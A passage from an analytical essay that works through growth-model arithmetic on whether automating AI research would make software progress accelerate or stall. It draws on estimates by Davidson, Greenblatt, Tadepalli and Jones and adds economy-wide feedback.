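Suppose the three terms together fall short of β by 0.2, so each doubling of technology takes about 15% longer than the last. One company starts out doubling its technology once a year. Its rival is identical except that its AI researchers are ten times as effective from the start, which makes k ten times as large.

| Time since the start | Doublings per year, with k | Doublings so far, with k | Doublings per year, with 10k | Doublings so far, with 10k |
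|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0.88 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 years | 0.42 | 6.3 | 0.67 | 19.5 |
| 100 years | 0.07 | 19.5 | 0.07 | 35.6 |

After one year, the rival is exactly where the first company will be after ten, but it has also reached the harder problems sooner. After a century, both companies need 14 or 15 years for each doubling. The rival's technology is still about 70,000 times as good as the first company's, but it improves hardly any faster. Charles Jones makes the same kind of argument about education, that schooling raised the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate.

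Many of the advantages that people cite for AI researchers belong in k because they are one-time gains. Greenblatt counts working at all hours as a threefold gain in speed, but later models can't repeat that gain. A company can replace its average staff with copies of its best researcher only once. The thirtyfold thinking speed that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation is also a single jump. Speed and quality change whether the loop stalls only if each new generation of AI is faster or better than the last.

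A one-time gain can still matter more than anything else for the first few years. The rival in the table gets more than six doublings in its first year, even though its loop is a stalling one. If the loop accelerates, a larger k makes every doubling arrive sooner. The chip-like loop that reached infinity after 28 months would get there in under three months if k were ten times as large.

Studies of human researchers, such as physicists or immunologists, show at most how much a given step up in ability is worth. Calculating q also requires knowing how many such steps AI improves by each time its technology doubles, which can't be learned from studying people's careers.

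### What tenfold effective compute has to achieve

Effective compute is a convenient unit for A because Davidson and Greenblatt have both estimated the effect of a tenfold increase in it. The calculation below uses their figures, but neither of them reports the result.

Davidson and Houlden's medians are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and, when A counts parallel copies, β = 0.25. They treat one doubling of effective compute as worth two doublings of copies, so research gets harder twice as fast per doubling of effective compute, and β becomes 0.5. With unchanged research effort, ten times as much effective compute would cut the growth rate by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. To keep the loop from slowing down, AI therefore has to become at least 3.2 times as useful to research with every tenfold increase in effective compute.

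Davidson's conversion of quality into copies implies a factor of 4, and his check against a survey gave 2.2. Greenblatt expects a tenfold increase to bring better researchers, 3 times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. The extra copies speed up research by a factor of 3^0.3, or 1.39, and the extra speed by a factor of 1.25^0.5, or 1.12. Together they speed it up by a factor of about 1.55, which raises the survey-based figure from 2.2 to 3.4.

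| Effect of tenfold effective compute | Speed-up of research (3.2 needed) | Next doubling of effective compute | Pace after a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's conversion | 4.0 | 7% shorter | 4 times the initial pace |
| Survey-based check, quality only | 2.2 | 12% longer | one-ninth |
| Survey-based check, plus Greenblatt's copies and speed | 3.4 | 2% shorter | 1.6 times |

The total in the last row barely passes the threshold of 3.2. Without the gain in speed, it would be 3.1 and the loop would slow down very slightly. In practice, progress would be exponential at a roughly constant rate in both cases. The difference between speeding up and slowing down becomes large only when the total is well away from 3.2.

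### Checking the units

The factor of 4 already includes the half-doubling of copies that comes from running a better model more cheaply, so multiplying it by Greenblatt's copies as well would count that half-doubling twice. Without it, the gain from better capabilities is 10^(1.5 × 0.3), or 2.8.

The two estimates are thus closer than 4 and 2.2 suggest. They are 2.8 and 2.2 for quality alone, and 4 and 3.4 with all the gains included. By both estimates, quality alone does not stop the loop from stalling, but all the gains together do.

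The threshold of 3.2 doesn't depend on how much a better model is worth. Davidson and Houlden value better models at two doublings of copies, and dividing their r of 1.2 by that factor of two leaves 0.6 doublings of effective compute per doubling of research effort. With αλ at 0.3, β is 0.3/0.6, which is 0.5 again. If they had used 1.7 doublings instead of two, r would have fallen in proportion and the threshold would still be 3.2.

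It does depend on λ, and they say they know of no good evidence about its value. The table keeps α at 0.5 and varies λ, adjusting β each time so that the model still fits the same history.

| λ | Speed-up needed | Davidson's conversion | Survey-based check, plus copies and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 10 | 4.3 |

The test gets easier the worse human researchers are at working in parallel (a lower λ). If adding people to the field achieved little, then effective research effort grew slowly in the past. Software improved anyway, so ideas can't have been getting harder to find very quickly. A gain in quality that doubles the pace of research then more easily offsets the rising difficulty. Davidson's conversion passes in every row because it measures quality as an equivalent number of copies, so its result rises and falls with λ. The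 survey-based figure passes only if λ is below about 0.66.

Other estimates of β would change the threshold too. The AI Futures Model's β of 0.315 would lower it to about 2.1, so even the 2.2 from quality alone would exceed it. This comparison is rough because the two models measure research effort differently. Epoch AI suggests that better data might account for most past software progress. If so, the number of people designing algorithms may be a poor measure of the effort behind that progress.

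### How fast does quality rise?

The figure of 2.2 is based on Greenblatt's ranking of human professionals, but he prefers to measure ability in standard deviations. In the Redwood Research essay, he places the median employee of an AI company about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for a field of two million people, and the best few employees about 4.5 above it. If a staff of top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as a staff of median ones, each of the three standard deviations between them multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.84.

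Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises researcher quality by 1.2 standard deviations, or a factor of 2.1. Including the gains from copies and speed, the total factor is 3.2, almost exactly at the threshold below which the loop stalls. If quality rose by one standard deviation instead, the total would be 2.9 and the loop would stall. With two standard deviations, it would be 5.3 and progress would clearly accelerate.

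His evidence covers this whole range. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the last by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on a mathematics exam, using roughly ten times the effective compute. The Go program AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in training. The correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests a gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations.

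The estimate from language models deserves the most weight, since they are the systems that would do the research. AlphaGo Zero also searched through possible moves while playing, and Greenblatt thinks its gains might have been closer to one standard deviation without the search. But Go programs went so far past the best human players that he doubts even a billion Earths would produce someone who could beat today's best one, so progress needn't slow down at the top of the human range. It is uncertain whether superhuman ability helps in AI research as much as it does in Go. Greenblatt thinks the benefits could plausibly diminish steeply just beyond the best humans, although nothing like this is visible among humans.

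The exponents may also change over time. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that its simulation looked far more rigorous than the guesses behind it. Davidson defended the simulation as a way to make the assumptions visible, but agreed that the estimate of how far software can improve was especially ungrounded. He also thought it quite plausible that r is already below 1. Even if r started higher, he saw a good chance that it would fall below 1 at some point over ten orders of magnitude of improvement. The arithmetic here has the same weakness, because meeting the condition by 3.4 to 3.2 is little evidence that it will still be met at the tenth tenfold increase.

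### When one gain can't replace another

Expressed as exponents, Greenblatt's estimates for copies and speed contribute 0.14 and 0.05, and the survey-based estimate for quality contributes 0.34. The total is 0.53, just above the β of 0.5 needed to keep the loop from stalling. Quality supplies almost two-thirds of that total, but without the copies it would fall to 0.39 and the loop would stall.

A coordination limit like Trammell's could stop a company from using more copies than it already has. The total would then drop to 0.39, and each doubling of effective compute would take about 8% longer than the last. To keep the total above 0.5, the number of copies the company can use has to rise at least 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Coordination tools therefore have to improve almost as fast as the supply of copies grows.

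A shortage of chips for experiments is a bigger obstacle. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, α falls toward zero as thinking becomes plentiful, and copies and speed both drop out of the condition. If better judgment makes every experiment more valuable, q stays in the condition, and the loop accelerates if tenfold effective compute improves judgment at least 3.2-fold, so neither 2.2-fold nor 2.8-fold is enough. If better researchers only amount to more thinking, q drops out too, and no term remains to offset β.

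Better software can also reduce the resources each experiment needs, an effect the equation leaves out. Past researchers had this benefit too, so the historical β already reflects some of it, and a separate term would count that part twice.

The combined condition adds its terms together, so it also assumes that a large enough gain of one kind can make up for a small gain of another. Tadepalli rejects this, arguing that the slower of two kinds of improvement determines whether progress accelerates. If AI only gets more done on the tasks it can already do (efficiency), the tasks that still need people hold up progress. If it only learns to do more tasks (capability), the company has to spread the same computing power across more and more tasks.

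Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to research, the equivalent of r, is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52. Under this condition, the surplus in capability can't make up for a shortfall in efficiency, as it could if the two were added, so the loop is again on the threshold. The loop accelerates in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than learning everything else in the model.

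Capability in this model isn't quite the same as quality. If an AI system that already chooses experiments learns to choose better ones, it gets more research out of the same computing power without taking over any new task. That improvement would count as efficiency in the model, not capability. But Tadepalli calibrates efficiency with data on how cheaply AI can reach a fixed level of performance, which wouldn't show better judgment. If judgment is also improving, the efficiency estimate and the 49% chance of acceleration are probably both too low.

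### The whole economy

If extra productivity only raised the number of AI researchers in proportion, growth would stall at the β of about 3 estimated for the US economy, even with AI doing all the research. But an economy can also build more machines, including chips, which strengthens the loop.

Suppose AI does all research, and society spends a constant share of its output on research. When productivity, A, doubles, output doubles at once. People invest part of the extra output in new machines, which raise output again. If machines have a weight of *a* in producing goods, output eventually grows as A^(1/(1−a)), and research spending grows in proportion. With λ = 1, growth accelerates if 1/(1−a) is larger than β.

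| Weight of machines in production | Increase in research when productivity doubles | Result if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | stall |
| 1/3 (roughly today's) | 2.8 times | stall |
| 1/2 | 4 times | stall |
| 2/3 | 8 times | steady growth |
| 3/4 | 16 times | acceleration |

On these assumptions, to keep the loop from stalling, machines would have to take over not only research but also much of the work of producing goods. The result is the same with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5.

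Adjusting for the falling average ability of past human researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu do, could lower β from about 3 to 1.9. Machines would then need a weight of just under one-half. With slightly slower growth in the number of researchers, the adjusted β is 1.4, and today's weight of one-third would be enough once AI did all the research. The adjustment is based on how graduates' pay has spread out since 1960, which is limited evidence for such a large change.

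Rising quality among AI researchers could also close the gap. With machines at one-third and β at 3, AI researchers would have to become 2.8 times as effective each time economy-wide productivity doubled. Productivity takes about 70 years to double at 1% a year, and AI has been improving far faster than this requires. But if research on AI software stalls, this improvement stalls too, and the rest of the economy gets only a one-time gain. The economy-wide result therefore depends partly on the loop inside AI companies.

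### Loops that feed each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

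Two loops that would each stall alone can accelerate together. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of software makes the next one take 1.07 times as long, and each doubling of chip performance makes the next one take 1.15 times as long. Suppose also that each doubling in either field makes progress in the other 1.15 times as fast. After both have doubled once, software improves about 1.07 times as fast as before, while chips improve at the same pace as before. Software then doubles more often than chips, which speeds up chips as well.

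In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Burtsev concludes that if competing organizations share improvements, the field as a whole can amplify its own progress even when no single organization does. Looking only at one company's loop may therefore make us too pessimistic about progress outside it.

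In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects the large gains to take much longer, because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so in a model with strong bottlenecks, even an unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate these effects from the history of automation in the United States. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), one of their results is a gain in output of only 4% by 2040, with any explosion in growth perhaps becoming visible in the next century. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation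 to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by then.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones fully accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Davidson and colleagues account for bottlenecks, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is largely about how fast it will spread, and a model fitted to past automation will tend to predict that it spreads slowly. Tractors and spreadsheets each took over a few tasks and then stopped, whereas one AI system can learn many. Still, much of the economy consists of physical work, such as bricklaying, which better research judgment doesn't do.

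The slow forecasts for the economy are therefore weak evidence about AI software, where nearly all the work happens on computers. The fast forecasts also need more support. Cunningham and colleagues list two tasks for future work: estimating the condition for acceleration when economic feedback is included, and adding research taste to the model.

Jones and Tonetti's history also contains a good example of a continuing gain. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine's advantage over a person at the same task doubles about every 23 years. Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.
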